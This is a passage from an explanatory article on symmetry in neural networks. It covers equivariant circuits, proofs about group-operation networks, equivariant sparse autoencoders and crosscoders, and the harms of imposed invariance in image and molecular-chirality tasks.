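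The copies may not look like simple copies. In the small networks that Shahverdi and colleagues trained to handle mirrored pictures, some filters had a partner that was mirrored and reversed in sign. In a network with eight attention heads, two heads exchanged roles when the picture was flipped, while most mirrored their own pattern. A researcher who compared each filter only with plain mirror images would miss some of these relationships. Shahverdi and colleagues' theorem can guarantee that a symmetry acts on the inner layers of certain networks, but not what form it takes.

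A more serious risk is that one member of a family has different wiring. Suppose the equation predicts four equal weights, but the real values are 2, 2, 2 and 10. Averaging them gives a template value of 4, which matches none of the four and hides the exception. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may have "a small exception" of this kind. Their examples are also neater than average, because they chose some of the curve and hue detectors for their clean weights.

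*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports one such irregularity. An earlier neuron that responds to a contrast between textures seems to serve as just another source of information about fine texture, although it already has a direction and should feed the detectors according to it.

### Rebuilding the curve circuit by hand

Researchers can test whether a template captures a circuit by building a new circuit from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the main ideas of InceptionV1's curve detection from its weights and used them to build an artificial version from scratch. When they showed both versions drawn curves, the artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of angles and radii.

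This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of the weights, because a mistake about the main mechanism would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently. But it doesn't show the explanation is complete. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and drawn curves are much simpler than photographs. If one of the ten natural neurons had a rare second function, the artificial version could lack it and still match the natural neuron on every drawn curve.

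### From a symmetry to a proof

Researchers can test an explanation more strictly on a small mathematical task, where they know every possible input and the right answer to each. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn to multiply the members of a group. Its main example is the group of all 120 ways to reorder five items. The network receives two reorderings, x and y, and must output the single reordering xy that has the same effect as applying both. It scores each of the 120 candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

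Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is a simpler task of the same kind. If one input moves forward by two hours, the right answer does too. Suppose a network's 12 scores always move around the clock in the same way when either input moves. If this network gets 3 + 4 = 7 right, it must also get 5 + 4 = 9 right. The same reasoning covers all 144 sums, so one correct answer proves that the network is always correct.

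For reorderings, the corresponding property is

s(z | gx, yh) = s(g⁻¹zh⁻¹ | x, y)

where s(z | x, y) is the score of candidate z for the inputs x and y, and g and h are any two reorderings. Wu and colleagues found that many of their networks came close to this property, although nothing in the architecture enforced it.

They traced it to circuits that represent each reordering by a matrix. The matrix shuffles a small set of vectors among themselves, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each circuit adds the following amount to the score of z:

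−Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′ in the set, ρ gives the matrix for a reordering, and a is a fixed vector. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves the order unchanged, so the first bracket is just b · b′. This is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but then the second bracket is zero. The right answer therefore avoids the largest penalties. For some choices of ρ, Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer always gets the highest score.

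The formula also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. A circuit needs at least one neuron for each pair of vectors, so a four-dimensional representation with a set of five vectors needs at least 25 neurons. Another four-dimensional representation of the same group needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons. Networks learn this second representation much less often, which earlier researchers could not explain from its dimension alone.

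To check the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it on one pair of inputs and measure the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the best wrong score. By symmetry, the margin is the same for every pair.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that margin for each pair of inputs.
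4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of them.

For example, if the idealized margin is 10 and the real network can reduce it by at most 7, the margin is still at least 3, so the network gives the right answer.

The 100 trained networks averaged 100% accuracy. The program took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair of inputs. In theory, this speed advantage grows in proportion to the size of the group. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but could guarantee nothing for roughly half.

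Many of the networks that failed had at least one of two faults: the vector a was not the same for every pair, or the circuit lacked some of the pairs. Either fault breaks the argument for symmetry. Among the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. This symmetry-based explanation can therefore fit one network and not another, even when both behave equally well on every input.

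The same test also exposed weaknesses in an earlier explanation, which relied on subsets of the group called cosets. Turned into a similar program, it gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100 networks. Its supporters had tested it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results still pointed in its favor. (A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation than a successful one is for it, because the program may simply have used overly cautious estimates.)

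Later theory gives some reason to expect this kind of structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, under idealized training, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation, a way of writing the group as matrices that cannot be split into smaller independent parts. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis from pairs of group members to longer sequences.

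The symmetry made the explanation much quicker to check, but it did not make the circuit easy to find. Two earlier teams studied the same kind of network, which had only one hidden layer, on a task whose mathematics they knew completely. Both found real patterns in the neurons but missed the sets of vectors that connect them. The running time of a proof does not include the months of human work that may go into finding the explanation.

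### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how hard it is to find a circuit with and without an imposed symmetry. The forced-rotation network had no equally accurate counterpart, and the symmetry in Wu and colleagues' networks was learned. No published study appears to have trained two networks that differed only in whether a symmetry was imposed, then measured how hard it was to find the same circuit in each. Work on interpretability tools that use symmetry, such as *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) and *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), doesn't make this comparison either, and the second paper leaves circuit tracing to future research.

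Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls an AI system legible to the extent that people can understand how it represents concepts internally. Levine notes that two systems can behave identically but differ in legibility, and encourages mathematicians to design architectures that learn the same task more legibly. Building in equivariance is an obvious way to try this, but the evidence that it helps is mostly indirect.

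To compare the networks fairly, researchers would have to decide what to match. A layer with 160 neurons in 16 rotated copies has only ten distinct oriented features, while an ordinary layer of the same size could have up to 160. The symmetric layer might then be easier to understand just because it does less. Giving both layers 160 distinct features would require 2,560 neurons in the symmetric one. Matching the networks by accuracy would be more useful to someone choosing between them, though they would probably differ in size. The researchers' experience with InceptionV1 could also give one network an unfair advantage, so they should not know in advance which features to expect.

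Whether a symmetry makes circuits easier to find might also depend on how the designer imposed it. Built-in equivariance gives the researcher a complete list of which neurons are copies of which. Canonicalization can remove the need for some copies, since a network that only receives images of left-facing dogs gains little from a pathway for right-facing ones. Augmentation provides no list of copies, and it could add a right-facing pathway that the researcher then has to find.

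## Should interpretability tools assume the symmetry too?

Researchers can also build a symmetry into the tools they use to inspect a network. A sparse autoencoder normally receives one list of activations at a time and has no information about which lists come from rotated copies of the same picture. This doesn't matter if the layer is invariant, because every copy produces the same list. Otherwise, the autoencoder may need a separate feature for each orientation of the same thing.

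Suppose one neuron responds to dogs facing left and another to dogs facing right. A photograph of a left-facing dog gives the activations (3, 0), and its mirror image gives (0, 3). An ordinary autoencoder would learn one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), with nothing to link them. Similarly, the autoencoders that Gorton trained on InceptionV1 learned separate features for curves at different angles.

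Erdogan and Lucic argue in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* that the copies cause problems beyond a longer list of features. If the autoencoder has too few features for all the copies, it learns directions that match none of them. If it has enough, many of the directions overlap and are harder to interpret.

### Separating a feature from its orientation

Sparse autoencoders rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions:

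ψ(x) = z₁(x)d₁ + z₂(x)d₂ + …

Here ψ(x) is the list of activations for the input x, each d is the direction of a feature, and each z is that feature's strength. Erdogan and Lucic extend the hypothesis to transformed inputs:

ψ(gx) = z₁(x)Md₁ + z₂(x)Md₂ + …

The strengths stay the same, and a matrix M changes the directions. M depends on the transformation but not on the input. In the dog example, there is now a single feature, "dog", with strength 3 and direction (1, 0). The matrix for the mirror flip swaps the two numbers, which turns this direction into (0, 1).

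The method has two parts, which the researchers train separately. The first is an autoencoder that should produce the same code, or list of strengths, for every member of an orbit. From this code it rebuilds the activations for one chosen member, such as the upright picture. The second part is M. For quarter-turns, training adjusts M to minimize

‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖²

where p is the number of quarter-turns. M starts as the matrix that changes nothing, which would be correct for an invariant layer. (Groups that also contain flips need a second matrix.) To rebuild the activations for a turned picture, the researchers take the autoencoder's upright version and multiply it by M once for each quarter-turn. They therefore have to know how far the picture has been turned.

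Erdogan and Lucic tried three losses for the autoencoder. In the loss formulas, x is the upright picture, E computes the code, and D rebuilds activations from the code.

- **Canonical reconstruction:** ‖ψ(x) − D(E(ψ(gx)))‖². The autoencoder receives the activations for a turned picture and has to output those for the upright one.
- **Latent invariance:** the ordinary reconstruction error for the upright picture, plus a penalty ‖E(ψ(x)) − E(ψ(gx))‖² for any difference between the two codes.
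- **Output invariance:** the same reconstruction error, plus a penalty ‖D(E(ψ(x))) − D(E(ψ(gx)))‖² for any difference between the two reconstructions.

In all three, the autoencoder only ever has to rebuild activations for the upright picture.

### Recovering known features

The first experiment used a toy model with 8, 16, 18 or 32 known features in a 16-dimensional space. A fixed matrix moved each feature through an orbit of at least four versions. With 32 features and orbits of four, the 16 dimensions had to hold 128 directions.

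As the number of features grew and their directions interfered more, the equivariant autoencoders recovered the true features better than the ordinary ones, even though they reconstructed the inputs less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary autoencoders reconstruct better because they learn directions that match no true feature but help reconstruct many different inputs.

The equivariant versions were still far from perfect. In a rerun with 32 features and a randomly chosen canonical member for each orbit, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. A probe that used only the best learned feature detected a true one with an F1 score between 0.29 and 0.45. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

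### How well does one matrix describe a rotation?

The method depends on M accurately describing how a rotation changes the activations. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) had already provided some evidence for this, showing that most layers of the networks it studied change in an easily predictable way when a picture is flipped or rotated.

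Erdogan and Lucic tested M on artificial images of shapes, photographs of galaxies and microscope images of blood cells. The table gives their results for quarter-turns. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of the error from assuming invariance that M removed.

| Network and images | Variance explained if activations don't change | Variance explained by M | Error removed by M |
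|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, shapes | 17.6% | 99.3% | 99% |
| Fully connected network, shapes | 66.8% | 99.8% | 99% |
| ViT, shapes | 95.0% | 98.1% | 62% |
| Galaxy network, galaxies | 90.8% | 94.2% | 37% |
| Blood-cell network, cells | 77.7% | 88.3% | 48% |

M explained over 97% of the variance in every shapes experiment. For the ViT, however, that figure is high mostly because the activations changed little. On the galaxy and cell images, M removed less than half of the error. A single matrix may be too simple for networks trained on real images, or the change that M misses may be noise.

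### Are the resulting features more useful?

Real networks have no list of true features, so Erdogan and Lucic trained probes to see what information the autoencoders had kept. Each of the four quadrants in a shapes image held one of eight shapes. The probes answered 180 yes-or-no questions about which shapes were present, where they were and which way they were turned. The table shows F1 scores for quarter-turns, averaged over the three networks, when the autoencoder could use four features at a time and the probe kept four features.

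| Question | Ordinary | Ordinary, four times as many features | Best equivariant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shape present? | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Is it present in this position? | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Is it present in this position and orientation? | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

Some of this advantage probably comes from M, because multiplying the reconstruction by M the right number of times adds information about how the picture was turned, which the ordinary autoencoders don't receive. The gain was smallest on the first question, which doesn't depend on orientation. The gap also narrowed with more features, and in one test that included flips, the wider ordinary autoencoder did better at finding positions.

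The equivariant autoencoders again gave the most accurate probes on the galaxy and cell images. But the probes only had to identify four types of galaxy and 18 types of cell, which don't depend on orientation, so an autoencoder could discard orientation without making the probes less accurate.

Reconstruction was generally worse on both sets of real images and on the ViT, but it tended to be better on the two smaller shapes networks. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that good reconstruction is an unreliable sign of useful features. Probing is a reasonable alternative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that a probing test was the most reliable of six common measures for language models. But even that test was poor at separating variants of the same design, so small differences between the three losses may mean little. Latent invariance was the best of the three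 losses on cells and the worst on galaxies.

### One block for each transformation

An earlier method, from Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, doesn't require one matrix to describe every feature. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several sets of activations, such as those of two networks, from one code. In a group crosscoder, the sets are one network's responses to transformed versions of the same image.

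Gorton used 16 rotations and their mirror images, so each feature had 32 blocks, one for each transformation. The encoder received only the activations for the original picture and had to predict all 32 sets of activations. Each block could hold any direction, but a feature had the same strength in all its blocks.

Rotating a feature then only rearranges its blocks. To test whether two features belong to the same family, the method tries all 32 rearrangements and keeps the highest cosine similarity. On InceptionV1, this grouped the features into clearer families than an ordinary autoencoder did, and the families largely matched those researchers had found by hand.

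Comparing the blocks within a feature also reveals that feature's symmetry. A curve feature's blocks matched only after a full turn, while a line feature's matched after a half-turn. Gorton did not have to specify these symmetries in advance, but did have to choose the group.

The blocks make the tool large. For a layer of 256 neurons, 1,000 features and 32 transformations, the decoder has about 8.2 million weights. Erdogan and Lucic's approach needs only one block and two matrices, or about 387,000 weights, because it assumes that all features transform by the same rule.

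### Reading activations that move

A researcher can also go wrong by treating equivariant activations as ordinary ones. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024) point out in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations* that an equivariant network represents each object by an orbit of activations. Which member of that orbit a researcher sees may depend only on how someone prepared the input file.

In the two-number example, (5, 2) and (2, 5) represent the same object, but the distance between them is about 4.2. The distance from (5, 2) to (4, 3), a different object, is only about 1.4. A program that groups nearby points would therefore group (5, 2) with (4, 3) instead of (2, 5). Sorting the numbers in each pair fixes this, since the first object is then always (2, 5) and the other is always (3, 4). Hansen and colleagues prove that, for lists of numbers, sorting exactly preserves the shortest distance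 between any two orbits.

One test of this used a network that compresses and rebuilds molecules from QM9. Reordering the atoms reorders the network's activations in the same way. In a two-dimensional plot of the raw activations, molecules with similar properties were scattered at random. Sorting the activations revealed a clear pattern and made predictions based on neighboring molecules more accurate. Results were similar for images of rotated digits and for an ordinary convolutional network trained with augmentation, so the problem is not limited to networks with built-in equivariance.

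*Deconstructing equivariant representations in molecular systems* (2024) examined a network that predicts energy and found that the part of its activations that rotation leaves unchanged contained most of the visible structure. The other parts were noisier.

However, an invariant summary can still discard information an auditor needs. Hansen and colleagues note that replacing all activations with zero is also invariant, yet it destroys everything. Even sorting discards the original order. That order doesn't matter for identifying which molecule the network received, but an auditor may want to know whether the network responds differently to the two orders.

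### When the tool is more symmetric than the network

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, argue that a faithful explanation should have the same symmetry as the network it explains. They show that any method can be made invariant by averaging its explanations over each orbit, but they advise doing this only if the network itself is invariant. If a probe gives a concept a score of 0.9 for a picture and 0.1 for its mirror image, averaging gives both a score of 0.5 and hides the difference.

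This advice is hard for an auditor to follow, because the auditor may be trying to find out whether the network is invariant. Nearly invariant predictions don't guarantee that explanations of the network will respect the symmetry. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a convolutional network on shifted copies of its inputs until its predictions were almost invariant, but maps of which parts of the input mattered to it still didn't shift properly with the input.

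An equivariant autoencoder could hide an asymmetry in a similar way. The experiments above did not test for this, so the following example is an inference from the loss functions, not a published result.

The dog example could include a third neuron, which responds to a mark on the dog's collar only if the dog faces right. The researcher chooses the left-facing picture as the canonical one.

| Picture | Dog faces left | Dog faces right |
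|---|---|---|
| No mark | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Mark on collar | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 4) |

The autoencoder only has to rebuild the left-facing activations, which are always (3, 0, 0). It can do this perfectly with a single "dog" feature that has a strength of 3 for all four pictures. All three losses are then zero, even though the autoencoder ignores the third neuron.

M can't recover the missing information either, because the left-facing activations are the same with and without the mark. If 1% of the dogs have the mark, the best M predicts the average, (0, 3, 0.04), for every right-facing picture. With both directions equally common, M still explains about 98% of the variance. M can therefore miss the asymmetric feature and still explain as much variance as in the shapes experiments.

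The result depends on which picture is canonical. If the researcher had chosen the right-facing one, the autoencoder would have had to reconstruct the third neuron's activation too. Retraining the autoencoder with a different canonical picture is therefore a useful check.

A group crosscoder has the same weakness if its encoder receives only left-facing dogs. If it receives the original photographs, some will show marked dogs facing right, and it can learn the feature. Comparing the feature's blocks would then show that the third neuron responds when the dog faces one way but not the other. But a feature that responded only to upside-down dogs could still go undetected, because hardly any original photographs would activate it.

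### Evidence from comparing two networks

Crosscoders that favor shared features when comparing two language models can miss features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested several designs on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. All the designs learned these 102 later than the shared concepts. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that a standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even when their directions in the two models were almost unrelated.

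Jiralerspong and Bricken reduced the problem by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. This recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false alarms, a tradeoff they consider worthwhile in a safety audit. A designer could similarly reserve some features for each orientation, though larger symmetry groups would require more reserved parts.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and list a shared feature as exclusive to one side. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a language model before and after its training as a chatbot. A common type of crosscoder listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chatbot, but many of them were also present in the original model. An auditor who compared orientations this way would therefore have to check any feature that seemed to belong to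 only one.

### Checking what the tool leaves out

The check that Minder and colleagues used can be adapted to orientations. It examines the residual, meaning the part of the activations that the tool fails to rebuild:

e = ψ(gᵖx) − MᵖD(E(ψ(gᵖx)))

The residual is (0, 0, 3.96) for the marked dog facing right and (0, 0, −0.04) for an unmarked dog facing right. Averaging over all pictures would make the first value easy to overlook, so the auditor should keep the orientations separate and look at the largest residuals in each.

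The auditor can then train an ordinary autoencoder on all orientations and test whether the symmetric tool has lost any of its features. If a feature has direction d and strength f, the multiple of it that best fits the residual is

β = Σ f(d · e) / Σ f²‖d‖²

where the sums run over pictures. For the collar feature, d is (0, 0, 1) and f is 4 on marked right-facing dogs and zero elsewhere, so β = (4 × 3.96) / 16 = 0.99. Nearly all of the feature is in the residual. For the right-facing dog feature, β is zero, because the symmetric tool has captured it.

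Real residuals are never this clean. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear formula can predict about half of an ordinary autoencoder's error vector from a language model's original activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes such errors both to structure that doesn't suit the dictionary and to failures in fitting the dictionary. So a large residual isn't suspicious by itself, but a feature that the tool captures in one orientation and leaves out in another deserves more attention. Removing that feature from the activations would test whether the network uses it.

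The residual check misses an asymmetry that M can predict. If the third neuron responded to every right-facing dog, with or without a mark, M could map (3, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 4) exactly. The residual would be zero and the dictionary would still contain only "dog", because the asymmetry would be in M. To find it, the auditor would also have to inspect M or compare the network's outputs for the two pictures.

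## What happens when the data do not have the symmetry that was imposed?

Lin and colleagues trained a network in *Visual Chirality* to tell ordinary photographs from flipped ones, as a way to measure how far photographs are from being mirror-symmetric. If the data were perfectly symmetric, the network could do no better than 50%.

### Telling photographs from their reflections

The researchers took 700,000 Instagram photographs of people, made a mirror image of each, and kept 5,000 of the originals and their mirror images for testing. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and put each photograph and its mirror image in the same training batch. They also tested the trained networks on Flickr photographs, which include landscapes and close-ups as well as people.

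| Training images | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures, shrunk | 92% | 57% |
| Random crops | 80% | 59% |
| Random crops of pictures without text | 74% | 55% |

Lin and colleagues found the cues by mapping which part of each picture contributed most to the right answer, then grouping similar parts. Text was the strongest cue. When they removed pictures containing text, the network relied on shirts, whose buttons are usually on a consistent side, on watches, which people mostly wear on the left wrist, and on phones held up to a mirror. Guitars were also a cue, because the left hand is usually on the fretboard.

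A network trained on 70,000 portraits of faces, with no obvious cue to show which were flipped, could still spot flipped ones 81% of the time, and 60% of the time on a different collection. In the training portraits, people parted their hair from left to right about twice as often as the other way, and more than two thirds looked slightly to the left.

### Traces of the camera

The network that reached 92% often relied on the corners of a picture, where a person would see nothing useful. Lin and colleagues traced this reliance to how cameras process images.

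Let T be the mirror flip and J a processing step, such as compression. Suppose the two commute, meaning that their order makes no difference:

J(Tx) = T J(x)

This is the equation for equivariance, with the processing step in place of the network. If x and its mirror image Tx are equally likely before processing, J(x) and its mirror image are equally likely afterwards. A step that commutes with the flip therefore can't make symmetric data asymmetric.

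Two common image-processing steps often fail this test. The first is filling in missing colors, which is needed because most camera sensors record only one color at each pixel, in a repeating grid. A row of five pixels might record green, red, green, red, green, which is the same backwards. A row of four would start with green and end with red, so flipping it changes the pattern. Filling in the colors therefore commutes with the flip only if the picture is an odd number of pixels wide.

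JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks, starting from the left edge. The color blocks are 16 pixels wide, so a picture 20 pixels wide has a four-pixel strip left over on the right, which the flip moves to the left. Compressing and flipping therefore give the same result in either order only if the width is a multiple of 16. The other step can be swapped with the flip only at odd widths, and no odd number is a multiple of 16, so the two steps together leave a trace of the flip at every width.

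Lin and colleagues confirmed this with images of random colored noise, which contain no objects. Networks never beat 50% accuracy where symmetry was predicted, and were almost perfect where a trace was predicted. Random cropping removed the trace left by either step alone, but not the trace left by both together. The sensor's grid is symmetric about lines through the middle of a pixel column, and JPEG's grid is symmetric about lines between columns, so no shift of the image can align the two sets of lines.

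An asymmetry in a data set can therefore come from the process that produced the files and have nothing to do with their contents. It also doesn't have to cause harm, since mirroring a photo may put a watch on the wrong wrist but doesn't change whether the photo shows a dog or a cat.

### When does augmentation hurt?

The same kind of detector works for other symmetry groups. Lawrence and colleagues, who used one to find preferred orientations in molecular data, also worked out what its accuracy means. If an orbit has r members and member i makes up a share θᵢ of the data, the best possible accuracy is

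m = 1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θᵢ)

For digits that are always upright and a group of four quarter-turns, this gives a maximum accuracy of 1 − ½ × ¼ = 87.5%. The detector can't reach 100% because a quarter of the randomly turned digits end up upright. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the real detector reached 86.9%, so the digits' orientations are almost as far from symmetric as they could be.

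Lawrence and colleagues then trained networks with and without rotations and tested them on data in the original orientations. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and average error for the other two, which were to predict a molecule's dipole moment (how unevenly its electric charge is spread).

| Task | Rotation detector | No augmentation | Augmentation | Built-in equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
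| MNIST digits, accuracy | 87% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% (by averaging over turns) |
| ModelNet40 objects, accuracy | 94% | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| QM9 dipole size, error in debyes | 98% | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.131 |
| QM7b dipole direction and size, error in atomic units | 90% | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.041 |

Augmentation lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on ModelNet40 but reduced the error on both molecular tasks, even though all four data sets have strongly preferred orientations. The detector's score is therefore not enough to predict whether augmentation will hurt performance.

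A better guide is whether orientation helps to predict the answer. Lawrence and colleagues tested this by training a network on only an estimate of each item's orientation. On ModelNet40, it identified 12.5% of the objects, compared with 8.9% after they rotated the objects at random. On three QM9 properties, random rotation increased the error by only 2% to 5%. As an extreme case, they turned every QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along the same axis. A network without augmentation then beat an equivariant one because the orientation revealed most of the answer.

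This still doesn't explain why equivariance helps so much on molecules that are nearly always in a standard orientation. One possible reason is that the parts of a molecule point in many directions even when the whole molecule doesn't. When Lawrence and colleagues ran the detector on small neighborhoods of atoms from QM9, its accuracy fell from 98% to 66%. A network that recognizes a chemical group in any orientation can apply what it learns about that group throughout the data set. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they could not show that it caused the improvement.

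They also prove, for a simple linear model, that augmentation can hurt even if the right answer never depends on orientation. This can happen when there are more features than examples and a feature that changes under rotation closely tracks one that doesn't. The changing feature then provides useful extra information, which augmentation removes. With more examples than features and almost no regularization (a penalty on large weights), augmentation always helps in their model.

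But a network that relies on orientation loses accuracy when its inputs are rotated. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated the test data, the accuracy of networks trained without augmentation fell from 98.8% to 40.7% on MNIST and from 78.1% to 16.9% on ModelNet40. Giving up some accuracy on upright objects may be worthwhile if the network will also be used on tilted ones.

### Mirror-image molecules

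A chair has the same label in every orientation, so the ModelNet40 networks could no longer use orientation as a clue, but they never had to fit conflicting labels. For some molecules, applying the imposed symmetry changes the correct answer.

Enantiomers are pairs of molecules that are mirror images of each other but, like a left and a right hand, can't be rotated into each other. They have the same bonds, distances between atoms, energies, and boiling points, but they can behave very differently when they interact with other molecules that have a handedness, including the proteins in the body.

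Thalidomide is a well-known example. *Structural basis of thalidomide enantiomer binding to cereblon* (Mori, Ito and colleagues, 2018) examined how the drug's two mirror-image forms bind to its main target, a protein called cereblon. One form binds about ten times as strongly as the other, according to *GSF-χ* (Xie, Wang and Qiu, 2026).

A network that is invariant to reflection must predict the same binding strength for both. If the two forms are equally common and the network predicts strength on a logarithmic scale, its best answer is halfway between them. That is too low for one form by a factor of about 3.2, and too high for the other by the same factor. In general, if the right values are y₁ and y₂, the smallest possible average squared error is

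((y₁ − y₂)/2)²

This is the square of the target's asymmetric part, which no invariant network can learn.

Adams, Pattanaik and Coley (2021), in *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations*, tested four networks on a basic version of the problem, labeling molecules with one chiral carbon atom as R or S. Chemists use these labels for the two possible arrangements around such an atom.

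| Network | Geometry it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SchNet | Distances | 54.5% |
| DimeNet++ | Distances and angles | 65.7% |
| SphereNet | Distances, angles and twists | 98.2% |
| ChIRo | Distances, angles and twists | 98.5% |

Reflection leaves distances and ordinary angles unchanged but reverses the direction of a twist around a bond. Networks that use twists are invariant to rotations but not reflections, so their imposed symmetry group is smaller.

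DimeNet++ should have scored 50%, the same as guessing. It scored higher, probably because the shapes of the two molecules in each pair were generated separately and were not exact mirror images. In *Chi-Geometry* (2025), a benchmark built for this question, DimeNet++ did no better than guessing.

An ordinary network in the same benchmark that could respond to reflection also did no better than guessing. Removing the wrong symmetry makes the task possible, but the network still has to learn it. An architecture's name also doesn't reliably indicate its symmetry. *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels* (2026) lists the SE(3)-Transformer among designs that respond to reflection, while *Chi-Geometry* describes the version it tested as invariant.

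### One network, two kinds of output

An imposed symmetry, such as invariance to reflection, can prevent a network from predicting one output correctly without harming its predictions of another. Xie and colleagues' network predicts how strongly a molecule absorbs the two types of circularly polarized light, giving a spectrum with peaks that point up or down. Reflecting the molecule flips every peak but doesn't change the number of peaks or their positions.

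When Xie and colleagues removed the input that identifies which mirror form of a molecule the network has received, its predictions of peak direction fell to chance for one class of molecules. Its predictions of the number and position of the peaks barely changed. Anyone who checked only those two outputs would have missed the harm from reflection invariance.

Restoring information about handedness doesn't solve the problem. For molecules whose handedness comes from a single atom, the complete network predicted only 53.8% of peak directions correctly. Adams and colleagues' network did better on a related task, predicting which way a molecule turns polarized light, with 79.3% accuracy, compared with 50.0% when it had no information about handedness.

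### Symmetries that come with the file format

Designers can impose reflection invariance without meaning to. Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of the fragments it contains. In *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs*, Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues (2026) compared six setups based on common fingerprints, and all six assigned a distance of zero to every pair of stereoisomers, molecules that differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space. If two stereoisomers have different potencies, the data set seems to contain one molecule with two conflicting measurements. A cleaning program that merges duplicates could then delete the evidence that they differ.

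Benchmarks may also fail to test for this problem. The benchmark described in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* excludes pairs of molecules that differ in handedness, although its focus on similar molecules with very different potencies would seem to make it a natural place to look for this failure.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks*, used 11 pairs of enantiomers (mirror-image molecules) to test networks that predict how molecules smell. The pairs had 34 differences in smell labels in total. One network, OpenPOM, works from a flat diagram of atoms and bonds. It gave identical predictions for both members of every pair, so it could not get any of the 34 differences right.

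OpenPOM's overall score gave little sign of this. On the same 22 molecules, it scored 0.80 on a measure of how well it ranked molecules with a given smell above those without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The other network, Uni-Mol2, which takes the molecule's three-dimensional shape as input, scored 0.83. Unlike OpenPOM, Uni-Mol2 gave different predictions for the two molecules in each pair, but it ranked the right molecule higher for only 19 of the 34 labels, which is consistent with guessing given how few pairs there were.

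The limit also applies to programs that design molecules. *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) reports that point-cloud methods failed to capture handedness, while a method based on continuous fields succeeded.

### Which inputs bear the error?

If one member of each orbit is rare, a network can be badly wrong about it and still have a low average error. Suppose the right answer is 10 for an ordinary input and 0 for its mirror image, and mirror images make up 1% of the data. An invariant network minimizes its average squared error by answering 9.9 for both, which is off by 0.1 on ordinary inputs and by 9.9 on mirror images.

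The average squared error is only 0.99, compared with 25 if the two versions were equally common. If mirror images make up a share p of the data and the right answers differ by d, then

error on ordinary inputs = pd

error on mirror images = (1 − p)d

average squared error = p(1 − p)d²

If the task is asymmetric (d), an invariant network has to be wrong on some inputs, and the asymmetry of the data (p) determines which inputs it mostly gets wrong.

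For a dog classifier, d is zero, and ignoring which way the dog faces does no harm. ModelNet40 also has a d of zero, but orientation was a useful clue there, so losing it made the task harder, though a better network might recover the lost accuracy. When d is not zero, no invariant network can recover it, and the errors fall on inputs that share a recognizable property, such as being the rarer mirror form of a drug.

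### Random crops and the classes they hurt

Training on random crops assumes that the label still applies after cropping. Imposing a symmetry makes a similar assumption, although random cropping is not a symmetry group. For some classes, this assumption often fails. Earlier studies, including *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021), found that strong cropping improves average accuracy on ImageNet but lowers it for some classes, by as much as 20%.

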